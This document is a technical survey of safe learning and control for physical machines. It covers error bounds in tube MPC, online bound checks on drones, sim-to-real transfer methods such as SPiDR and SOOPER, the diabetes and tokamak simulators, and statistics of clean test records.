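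For the tank with an error of at most 0.2 per step, let $z$ be the planned level and $w$ the planned valve setting, so that $z_{t+1} = z_t + w_t$. The real setting is $u_t = w_t - 0.5(x_t - z_t)$, which corrects half of any deviation from the plan. By the same calculation that gave the tank's invariant set, a deviation that starts within 0.4 stays within 0.4. The tank's limits are at $\pm 1$, so the plan must keep $z$ between $-0.6$ and $0.6$. With an error bound of 0.4 per step, the plan would have to keep $z$ between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, and with a bound of 0.5 it would have to keep $z$ at 0.

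The width of the tube can also depend on the size of the control signal. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) derives a disturbance bound of the form $(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \bar v)\,\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ bounds the error of the fitted model and $\bar v$ bounds the size of the control signal. The same model error therefore does more harm when the control signal is large. Inaccurate sensors also widen the bound, and *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) shows how to convert the error in the estimated state into a disturbance bound.

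A controller can recover some of the lost range by learning. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) uses set-membership identification to shrink the set of possible models at each step, and keeps a plan based on the original set as a backup in case the updated problem has no solution. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) does something similar for machines whose sensors measure only part of the state. Both methods still need initial sets that contain the true values.

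### Checking the bound in flight

A bound can be right when a drone takes off and wrong a minute later. The framework of Fisac and colleagues, which they released in 2017 and published in 2019, therefore keeps testing the bound against new readings. It computes the probability

$$\lambda(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(d(x) \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) \mid \text{all readings so far}\big)$$

at the drone's present state, and the safety controller takes over if $\lambda$ falls below a threshold, even well inside the safe set. Suppose the interval is $\pm 0.98$, from an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If new readings move the estimate to 0.6 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, $\lambda$ falls from 95% to 78%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety controller would step in although 0.6 is still inside the interval.

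This check covers only the current state, so it can't guarantee safety further along the path. Fisac and colleagues also prove that the safety controller can keep the drone from crossing a contour of $V$ between it and failure if the bound holds all along that contour, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. But verifying that the bound holds along a whole contour requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time, so the flights used the simpler check.

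The drones had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. One began in mid-air with all the learner's gains at zero, so it fell. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After a minute, the learner was roughly following its target path. It learned slowly at first because the safety controller kept interrupting, and data from those interruptions didn't show the effects of the learner's own commands.

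In another flight, the system replaced the engineers' guessed bound of ±1.5 m/s² with one learned from ten seconds of data. The learned bound was less safe than the guess because it made the safe set too large, but the online check compensated. The drone soon measured remainders near the edge of the learned interval, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it away from the floor. These interventions stopped once the system used a bound learned from twenty seconds of data, which gave a smaller safe set, though still larger than the original.

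In the last experiment, a fan on the floor blew sideways and slightly upwards at the drone, a disturbance left out of the model, which had an error bound of ±2 m/s². The on-board controller worked harder to hold the drone level, which disturbed its vertical motion, so the error came from the sideways dynamics that the model omitted. The drone hit the floor repeatedly without the online check, but with the check it retreated and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

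The airflow grew stronger towards the floor, so the drone could detect it while there was still room to climb. A sudden gust just above the floor might not have left enough time. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) calls the retreat fast but overly conservative. In simulation, it updates the whole safe set when a new disturbance appears.

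More recent methods adapt the bound. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) widens or narrows it so that prediction errors exceed it in about a fraction $\delta$ of steps over time. With ten steps a second and $\delta = 1\%$, an error exceeds the bound once every ten seconds on average, and these errors may cluster just after conditions change. According to the paper, reducing the risk to zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

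*LBA-CBF* (2026) starts with a bank of candidate models and ignores those that predict recent data poorly. It allows only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. The safety guarantee holds only if the bank contains a model that represents the true safety condition and the method has not dropped that model. The paper proves that some tolerance for prediction errors would retain such a model, but gives no way to find the smallest such tolerance during operation. Keeping the whole bank avoids the risk of dropping the model but restricts actions more.

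### Measuring errors where it was safe to go

All these methods estimate the model's errors from states the machine has visited, but a learner needs the error bound most in states it hasn't visited yet. Testing the machine in those states may be unsafe if the bound is unreliable there, and would add little if the bound were already reliable.

Suppose the car's brakes weaken as they heat up, so that it decelerates at 7.5 m/s² in a stop from 10 m/s but at only 6 m/s² in a stop from 20 m/s. Engineers who test only up to 10 m/s find a shortfall of 0.5 m/s² from the assumed 8 m/s², however many times they repeat the test. They double it for safety and set $D = 1$. At 20 m/s they certify a gap of 28.6 metres as safe, and the car hits the obstacle at 7.6 m/s.

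Statistical calibration has the same limitation. The sets in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* apply to one policy and one distribution of starting states, but a learner keeps changing its policy. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the model's error directly, so a new controller matters only if it changes that error. This helps only if someone knows that the error is about the same everywhere.

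A safety filter can make the problem worse by changing which data the machine collects. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts a filter to the observed errors of a learned model and reports improved safety in simulation and on hardware. The paper offers no formal guarantee, and it notes that calibration can fail if the calibration data contain no recovery actions, which are the actions the filter commands when the machine is in danger.

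Physics partly solves this problem because it can predict how the remainder grows. A stop from 20 m/s puts four times as much heat into the brakes as one from 10 m/s. If the shortfall is proportional to the heat, the 0.5 measured at 10 m/s becomes 2 at 20 m/s, which is the right bound. The engineer then has to justify the proportionality instead of the number. A regularity assumption allows a similar extrapolation, but over shorter distances from the measured data.

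Engineers can also create dangerous conditions where they do little harm, as railways do when they test brakes with reduced grip. Such tests are useful only if they reproduce what matters in service. On 21 October 2024, a passenger train failed to stop in a passing loop near Talerddig in Wales, ran about 1,080 metres too far and collided with an oncoming train. One passenger died. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2026) describes the causes. Grip was low, though not exceptionally so for October, and the train approached too fast to slow down in those conditions. The train had two systems for dropping sand on the rails to restore grip, but neither dispensed any.

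According to RAIB, a possible underlying factor was that the signalling system's safety model assumed a predictable braking rate whatever the grip. The system supervised trains continuously, which had permitted smaller safety margins and made the trains depend more on their sanders. RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised this. The operator had routinely checked that the automatic sander released sand when a test button was pressed, but this test could miss electrical faults that stopped the sander from working in service.

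## What does a simulator supply, and what does the gap to reality cost?

An engineer can write a drone's vertical acceleration in one line and bound the formula's error. Modelling a walking robot takes a program that calculates the motion of every joint, the forces at the feet and the response of the motors. Such a simulator is usually too complicated for reachability calculations, but engineers can use it to train a policy.

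A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, and it practises much faster than a real one. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran up to 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At 50 steps a second, a real robot would need 46 days of non-stop operation to take 200 million steps. The trained policy can serve as a safe baseline, provided it behaves in reality as it did in simulation. Engineers can also use a simulator to test controllers from other sources.

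All of this depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same action in the same state. Unless stated otherwise, the safety limit below applies to expected total cost over a run.

### How one-step errors add up

As and colleagues bound the real cost of a policy using its simulated cost and the size of the gap between simulator and reality. They measure the gap at a single step by the Wasserstein distance $w$. If the simulator and the machine are deterministic, $w$ is the distance between their next states. If they are random, $w$ is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing up their possible next states.

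Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted cost on the real machine, starting from state $s$. The derivation assumes that $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states.

Imagine a run that starts in the simulator and moves to the real machine after $k$ steps. With $k=0$ its expected cost is the real cost, and as $k$ grows it approaches the simulated cost. Raising $k$ by one replaces a single real step with a simulated one. That shifts the next state by $w$ on average, which changes the remaining cost by at most $Lw$. Seen from the start of the run, discounting multiplies this change by $\gamma^{k+1}$. Adding up the changes for every $k$ gives

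$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + (\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)\,L\,\bar w \;=\; J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar w ,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average one-step gap over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, with earlier steps counting for more.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and an average gap of 0.01, the last term is $99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$. If the budget is 1, the policy's cost in simulation can be at most 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same gap would add only 0.09, because later errors are discounted more heavily.

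A large $L$ can make the bound useless. Suppose a fallen robot incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, for a total of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If one state leads to a fall and another state one unit away doesn't, $L$ is at least 100, and a gap of 0.01 adds 99 to the bound. No policy can cost more than 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. It works best for machines on which small errors don't grow.

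Since $\bar w$ covers only the states that the policy visits, designers can lower it by choosing a policy that avoids states the simulator models badly.

### Meeting the limit on average

Engineers usually respond to the gap with domain randomization. They train one policy across many simulators, each with randomly drawn values for physical properties such as mass, friction and motor strength. The safety budget then normally limits the average safety cost over all the simulators.

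Suppose a designer doesn't know how good a car's brakes are and gives half of the simulators strong brakes and half weak ones. A policy has a cost of 0 with strong brakes and 0.18 with weak ones, so its average cost is 0.09, within a budget of 0.1. But if the real car's brakes are weak, the policy's cost is 0.18, which exceeds the budget even though half of the simulators matched the car exactly.

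A designer could fix this by requiring the policy to meet the budget in every simulator, but that no longer works if all of the simulators are slightly wrong. As and colleagues give an example in which the learner makes a single choice and then stays either in a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, or in a state with neither. With one set of numbers that fits their example, action A leads to the costly state with probability 51% in every simulator and 52% in reality, and action B with probability 50% in every simulator and 51% in reality.

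With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 50.49, action A exactly meets the budget in simulation, and the learner chooses it because it has a higher reward. Its real cost is 51.48, which exceeds the budget by 0.99, the most the bound permits. Here $L$ is 100, and the average gap is 0.0001 because the simulator can be wrong only at the first step. The bound is loose for many systems, but this example shows that nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

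Training on a wider range of parameters doesn't necessarily help either. As and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated race car on a simple model without tyre forces, then tested it in a more realistic simulator that had them. When they widened the training range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the model still lacked tyre forces and the policy still violated the constraint.

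### A penalty for disagreement

If a designer knew the largest gap $w_{\max}(s,a)$ between any of the simulators and reality, they could use the bound to train safely by adding $\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,w_{\max}(s,a)$ to the cost of every step. The main theorem of As and colleagues is that any policy that meets the budget with this higher cost also meets it on the real machine. But they acknowledge that $L$ and the gap can be learned only from real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators in place of the gap.

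1. It runs the policy in many randomized simulators at once.
2. At every step, it has $n$ additional simulators predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. It calculates the variance of these predictions for each state variable and adds the variances up to get $v(s,a)$.
4. It replaces the cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.
5. It trains the policy on this cost with any algorithm for constrained problems.

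For example, if four simulators predict that a car will be at 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 metres, the variance is 0.0002. With $\lambda = 50$ the penalty is 0.01. If they predict 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, the variance is 0.02 and the penalty is 1, which might equal the penalty for a collision.

MOPO penalizes uncertainty in a similar way, but its models are neural networks fitted to logged data, whereas SPiDR's are simulators with different physical parameters. In a simulated task where a cart must swing up a pole, the disagreement was largest near the upright position and grew with the force on the cart. That makes sense, because a small push can decide which way an upright pole falls.

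A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. As and colleagues tried this on a real race car with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell, but not enough to meet the constraint. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. A smaller budget also requires the same caution where the simulator is accurate as where it is inaccurate.

### Trials on a car and a quadruped

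As and colleagues trained their policies entirely in simulation, with five random seeds per method, and tested them on a small remote-controlled car and a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot.

The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. The cost of a collision equaled the car's kinetic energy at the time, so faster collisions had higher costs. Leaving the arena also had a cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step when any joint was beyond 75% of its limit, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide. The 75% threshold leaves a margin, so exceeding it doesn't usually mean damage.

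| | Race car | Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomization | Met the budget in simulation, exceeded it by a wide margin in reality | Met the budget in simulation, exceeded it by a wide margin in reality |
| SPiDR | Met the budget in reality | Met the budget in reality and completed every trial without falling |
| RAMU, a robust learning method | Not among the reported real trials | Followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest |

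SPiDR lost little performance by being cautious. On the car it did better than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1 both methods lost a similar amount of performance between simulation and reality. The comparison with RAMU is less informative, because RAMU was trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU might transfer better combined with domain randomization.

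In six simulated tasks, where a different simulator stood in for the real system, SPiDR met every constraint and domain randomization met none. Eight simulators were enough to estimate the disagreement among them.

The real trials show that domain randomization can fail on hardware and that a penalty for disagreement can help, but there are too few trials to establish a low failure rate. A policy that completes ten trials without a fall could still have a true fall rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence, or as high as 45% if it completes only five.

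Choosing $\lambda$ also took some real data. As and colleagues recommend using simulation to pick a range that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. The operator then tries the largest value on the real system and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and they say this value can come from prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is. Someone therefore still has to justify the value before the first real trial, much like the error bound of a physics model.

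### Errors that all the simulators share

Like the networks in MOPO, simulators can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose a hundred simulators use braking rates between 7 and 8 m/s² for a car, and none models how brakes weaken when hot. They predict that the car will stop from 20 m/s in 25 to 28.6 metres. With hot brakes, the real car slows at 6 m/s² and needs 33.3 metres. A narrower range of braking rates would bring the predictions closer together and reduce the penalty, but the error would remain.

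The supporting theory in SPiDR includes a term for this. With high probability,

$$w_{\max}(s,a) \;\le\; C_1\,v(s,a) + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{C_3/n} + C_4/n ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics may be from the average of the simulators. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not $\varepsilon$, which As and colleagues call irreducible model mismatch. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the machine can do something to which the simulators give no probability at all. For the car with hot brakes, then, the assumption may simply be false.

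The theorem also assumes that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount, which rules out the case where they all make the same wrong prediction. As and colleagues consider this assumption mild because real systems are noisy. But a designer could satisfy it by adding random noise to every simulator, which would add no information about the brakes.

They checked the penalty against the actual difference in cost on their six simulated tasks. It was large enough on all six, but only barely for a walking humanoid. They could make this comparison because they had access to the system that stood in for reality.

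Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, propose adapting the policy during deployment instead. A neural network uses the first real observations to estimate what kind of environment the policy is in. The policy acts cautiously while this estimate is poor and takes more risk as it improves. Han and Feng claim to prove that this scheme is safe. However, because the network is trained on simulated experience, it may mistake a car with hot brakes for a familiar one with slightly weak brakes.

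### Testing in a second simulator

Testing a policy in a simulator built differently can reveal shared errors. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), Hsu, Ren and colleagues fine-tune the policy in a more realistic environment before it reaches the real robot, with a learned shield to override unsafe actions. As and colleagues object that such an environment takes substantial resources to run.

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tests a drone policy in a second simulator, Gazebo, which is more detailed than the one the policy trained in, and adds a separate low-level flight controller. Over 100 flights, the deepest intrusion on an obstacle per flight rose from an average of 0.1 millimetres to 18.8. The worst was 97.1 millimetres, and the paper suggests enlarging the obstacles by a corresponding margin during training. On a real drone the policy flew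 a tenth of these test cases without any intrusion.

The margin covers the difference between two simulators, but the difference between simulation and reality may be larger. The margin is still better founded than a guess, because the second simulator includes effects the first lacks.

### Certifying a region in simulation

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use a simulator to establish where a policy is safe. Their safety limits apply at every step of a fixed-length run. They first use an approximate linear model to certify that a small region of states is invariant under a simple controller, then train a neural policy and enlarge the region in stages.

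At each stage they draw new starting states and disturbances at random. If the policy fails in any scenario, they add the failures to the training set and try again. If it passes, they can claim with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. For a fixed policy, 459 scenarios in a row without a failure would support this claim, since $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. Repeated attempts weaken the claim, because each one gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.

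The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cart balancing a pole and 224 times as large for a drone. These figures differ so much because the cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve. If they refer to volume, each region grew by about 57% along a typical axis. In the enlarged regions, other learned policies failed in 7–20% of scenarios for the cart and 15–54% for the drone.

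The certificate covers the simulator's scenarios, not the real machine. In Curcio and colleagues' experiments, one cart policy passed the statistical test for the initial region but failed to stabilize the system in a later deployment test. Both first-stage drone policies failed in Gazebo. The final policies worked on the real cart and the real drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at them.

The simple controller had the strongest certificate, a mathematical proof for the linear model. In Gazebo it performed about as well as the neural policies. On the real drone it was slower, and it failed when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the controller's model. They conclude that the size of the verified region is a useful sign of whether a policy is ready for deployment. This seems plausible on this evidence, but they leave a closer link to real-world guarantees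 for future work.

### Choosing among simulated policies with real trials

Real trials can also correct the simulator's predictions. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses a simulator to prepare a large collection of policies and lets the robot choose among them. In one example, a robot hits a hockey puck across a surface with unknown friction.

In simulation, SafeAPT looks for a policy for each place where the puck might end up. It tests every candidate under several values of friction and other properties, scores it by its worst safety result, and keeps the safest one for each place. On the real robot, two Gaussian processes start from the simulated scores and learn how reality differs. One predicts reward and the other safety. The robot may try a policy only if

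$$\mu_c(x) - \kappa\,\sigma_c(x) \ge \text{limit},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the predicted safety score, $\sigma_c$ its standard deviation and $\kappa$ a chosen degree of caution.

Suppose a policy has a simulated safety score of 0.9, the limit is 0.6, and $\kappa\sigma_c$ is 0.2. The lower bound is 0.7, so the robot may try the policy. If the real score is 0.6, the model lowers its predictions for policies with similar outcomes, and a policy with a simulated score of 0.8 may no longer qualify.

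The approach resembles SafeOpt, but SafeOpt starts from a setting that is safe on the real machine. SafeAPT's first trial relies on simulated scores, so it may be unsafe if the surface is more slippery than any the simulator covered. Kaushik and colleagues therefore claim only to minimize violations. Dejavu avoids the risky first trial by estimating a simulated policy's cost from data collected by a safe baseline.

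### A simulator that replaced animal trials

Medicine has the best-known case of a regulator accepting a simulator as evidence. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much can lower their blood sugar dangerously. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator with 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in testing automatic insulin control (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, 2009).

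The simulator was accepted only as a substitute for animal tests. A controller that did well on the virtual patients could go straight to human trials. Those trials, with medical staff present, were the first check on the gap between the simulator and real patients.

The original simulator left glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, out of all 300 of its simulated patients, so comparing them with each other could not have revealed the omission. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) added the hormone and corrected the model of how the body uses glucose when blood sugar is low. The new version better described episodes of low blood sugar, which matter most for safety.

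Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues then compared the simulator with clinical data. According to the title of their 2014 paper, it "matches the glucose traces of a clinical trial". A further revision in 2018 let a patient's insulin sensitivity vary over the day. Until then the simulator had been designed around single meals, so a controller could pass its tests without being tested on the daily changes that real patients experience.

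Researchers have also used virtual patients like these to train learners. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used 2.1 million hours (about 240 years) of simulated data from 30 virtual patients. They trained and tested their policies in simulation, so their results don't measure the gap to real patients.

### Plasma control in a tokamak

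A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields to try to produce energy from nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them, without further training, on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. A policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

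As precautions, the designers varied uncertain plasma properties during training, over ranges taken from experiments, and modelled sensor noise and the behaviour of the power supplies. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the learned policy at a set time, so the policy began from a familiar state.

The plasma physicists also knew that their simulator represented some conditions poorly. They designed the rewards to discourage these conditions and stopped a simulated run whenever the plasma entered one, a technique they called learned-region avoidance. They used similar stopping rules to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. SPiDR also steers a policy away from doubtful states, but it finds them by comparing simulators. The physicists could identify regions where every version of their simulator was wrong, but only if they already knew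 about them.

The policies produced and held a variety of plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The experiments show that a policy can transfer from a good simulator to a complicated machine, but there was no proof that it would stay within the limits. Testing on TCV is also fairly low-risk because its plasmas last only a couple of seconds, whereas a sudden loss of control in a large reactor could damage the vessel.

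Tracey, Michi and colleagues reported up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), and confirmed the improvement with new experiments on TCV. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, on a model learned from the machine's past experiments. This avoids errors in simulated physics, but gaps in the experimental data limit the model. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on simulation and control for SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction. SPARC had not yet operated, so its first controllers will have to rely on simulators that nobody has yet compared with the machine.

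## How can a system improve on an imperfect baseline in live operation?

A policy, whether it came from an engineer, a log or a simulator, starts to build up a record as soon as it runs on a real machine. The record may suggest that the policy is safe, but a safe policy can still be slow or wasteful, because designers often achieve safety through caution. To improve on the policy, an operator has to judge how strong the evidence in the record is, then find a way to try new behaviour without losing the protection of the old policy.

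### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that every run violates the limit at some step with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. So 300 clean runs support a violation rate of at most 1%, and it takes about 30,000 to support 1 in 10,000. A machine that completes a run every minute gets there in three weeks, but one that completes a run a day needs 82 years. If a single violation occurs along the way, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the operator needs some 47,000 runs for the same claim.

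Independence is hard to satisfy when runs share conditions such as the weather. If a delivery robot slips on every run when the pavement is icy, and the pavement is icy on 5% of days, its violation rate is 5%. Over 300 runs in ten days, there is a 60% chance that none of the days is icy. An operator who treated those runs as independent would then report a bound of 1%. The data amount to ten observations, one per day, which support a bound of 26%.

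The record is also valid only while conditions stay the same. New tyres, a new season or a software update can each put it out of date. The problem is worst for a learner, which changes its policy after every episode, so no version runs long enough to collect a record.

The same reasoning works for costs. If the total cost of a run can't exceed $M$, and $n$ runs all have zero cost, the expected cost is at most about $3M/n$ with 95% confidence. If $M$ is 100, showing that the expected cost is within a budget of 5 takes 60 zero-cost runs. An imperfect baseline usually incurs some cost, so it needs more runs.

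Two recent methods let a new policy rely on the baseline instead of a track record of its own. SOOPER (Wendl et al., ICLR 2026) lets the learner act with the baseline ready to take over. Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) uses recorded runs of the baseline to evaluate a new policy before it acts. Both limit expected total cost, but neither rules out a violation at any particular step.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

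At every step, SOOPER adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The learner may take its proposed action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) \;+\; \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d .$$

$Q(s_t,a_t)$ estimates the total cost if the machine takes action $a_t$ and the baseline controls it from then on. If the sum reaches $d$, the baseline controls the machine for the rest of the episode. Simplex makes a similar check, but on states instead of costs.

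Suppose the cost budget is 5 and there is no discounting. The machine has accumulated a cost of 2.0 when the learner proposes an action. Taking that action and then following the baseline would add an estimated 2.5, for a total of 4.5. This is within the budget, so the machine takes the action, which adds 0.8 and brings the accumulated cost to 2.8. Taking the learner's next proposed action and then following the baseline would add an estimated 2.4, for a total of 5.2. This exceeds the budget, so the machine follows the baseline instead.

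This handover stays within the budget because the 4.5 in the earlier check already included the cost of switching to the baseline right after the first action. Wendl and colleagues repeat this argument step by step to show that the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget. If the learner's first proposal fails the check, the baseline runs the whole episode.

A disturbance can still push the machine into a state from which the baseline will incur a cost of 4, bringing the episode's total cost to 6.8. This can happen even when every check was correct, because the guarantee applies only to the average over possible disturbances.

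### Where the pessimistic estimate comes from

The baseline's own record is not enough to calculate $Q$, because the learner may hand over in states that the baseline never reaches by itself. SOOPER fills this gap with a model of the dynamics that it learns from all the data so far. It simulates the baseline in this model and calculates

$$Q(s,a) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big],$$

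where the simulated run starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes. MOPO uses the same kind of penalty.

The proof requires the model set to stay calibrated throughout learning. It also requires random disturbances of a known form, known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known norm bound on the dynamics. According to Fiedler and colleagues, nobody can supply that kind of norm bound for a real machine.

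The proof also requires a very large $\lambda$. For a system with $m$ state variables, the formula is

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's largest value, $\beta$ is the width of the model's confidence band in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, six state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this gives a $\lambda$ of about 6,800. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step would then add about 680 to the estimate, although the true total can never exceed 100. The baseline would take over at the first step of every episode until the model became extraordinarily accurate.

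In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter and estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks. On a task with a swinging pole, larger values of $\lambda$ kept the cost within the budget more reliably, and smaller values gave higher rewards. The networks can still share an error, as they can in MOPO. Their disagreement then doesn't reveal the error, and $Q$ is too low. The theorem therefore supports the rule, but its guarantee doesn't cover the implementation used in the experiments.

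### Learning to need the baseline less

Between episodes, the learner trains inside its model, where errors do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would hand control to the baseline, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from there. If that estimate is 40 and another route earns 60 without triggering the baseline, the learner learns to take the other route. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the learner got no signal that it had triggered the baseline, and its costs stayed high on two tasks.

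The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Real data from those states reduce the uncertainty, which lowers $Q$ and lets the learner stay in control for longer next time. An earlier method, ActSafe by As and colleagues, spends a fixed number of episodes reducing uncertainty before it starts on the task. SOOPER does both at once, which matters when a machine has to do useful work while it learns.

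Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward the learner loses during learning, compared with the best safe policy. Over $N$ episodes, the bound grows like $\sqrt{N}$, multiplied by a factor for how hard the dynamics are to learn. If that factor stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would make the bound on total loss 10 times as large, so the bound on average loss per episode would fall to a tenth.

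This result requires a better baseline than the safety result does. From every state, the baseline's expected cost must be no higher than the best policy's. Otherwise the learner can reach only policies that still let it hand over to the baseline without exceeding the budget. Suppose the best route for a car passes through a narrow gap at speed, and the baseline tends to hit the wall if it takes over there. The learner may never try that route, even if it could drive the route safely itself.

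### Tests in simulation and on a race car

In their main experiments, Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a robot that navigates around hazards. They trained each baseline on dynamics that differed from those of the test, used SPiDR to make it cautious, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and its final reward was at least as high as that of every other method that did so.

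SOOPER also met the budget on a version of the pole task in which its only input was small greyscale images. Wendl and colleagues also tested it with random errors of up to 0.25 added to actions that ranged from $-1$ to 1. These errors violate the proof's assumption about disturbances, but SOOPER stayed within the budget, presumably because the baselines were more conservative than necessary.

In one comparison, a robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its baseline had trained on. A hand-written rule that stops the robot also worked as a fallback and kept it within the budget, but learning was slower with this rule. Two versions that had a fallback but learned their own policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. A baseline that already does something useful therefore gives the learner a place to start as well as protection.

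SOOPER can also start from a log. For a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues used a fixed log of two million steps to train a cautious policy with MOPO and a method for handling the constraint. SOOPER then improved on this policy more than the other methods did and stayed within the budget. At 60 steps per second, two million steps are about nine hours of operation, which many plants record in a day. On a real machine, it would be harder to find nine hours that cover enough different actions.

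Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car acted 60 times a second, with delays in both the motors and the position measurements. The baseline came from a physics-based simulator. They report that after training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the baseline's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

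That is better evidence than most methods of this kind have, because the learning itself took place on hardware. But the experiment had only five repetitions on one small car, and the published curves are averages, so one repetition could have exceeded the budget even though the average did not.

In a second test on the car, Wendl and colleagues trained the baseline on a log of 25,000 real steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, instead of in the simulator. SOOPER again improved the policy within the budget. They still needed the simulator, though, because they used the policy from it to drive the car safely while recording the log.

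### Judging a policy from another policy's runs

SOOPER lets an unproven policy act from the first episode and relies on a timely handover. High-confidence policy improvement, a 2015 method by Philip Thomas and colleagues, instead keeps a candidate policy off the machine until runs of the current policy support it with high confidence, according to Tangri and Calliess. Dejavu builds on this idea.

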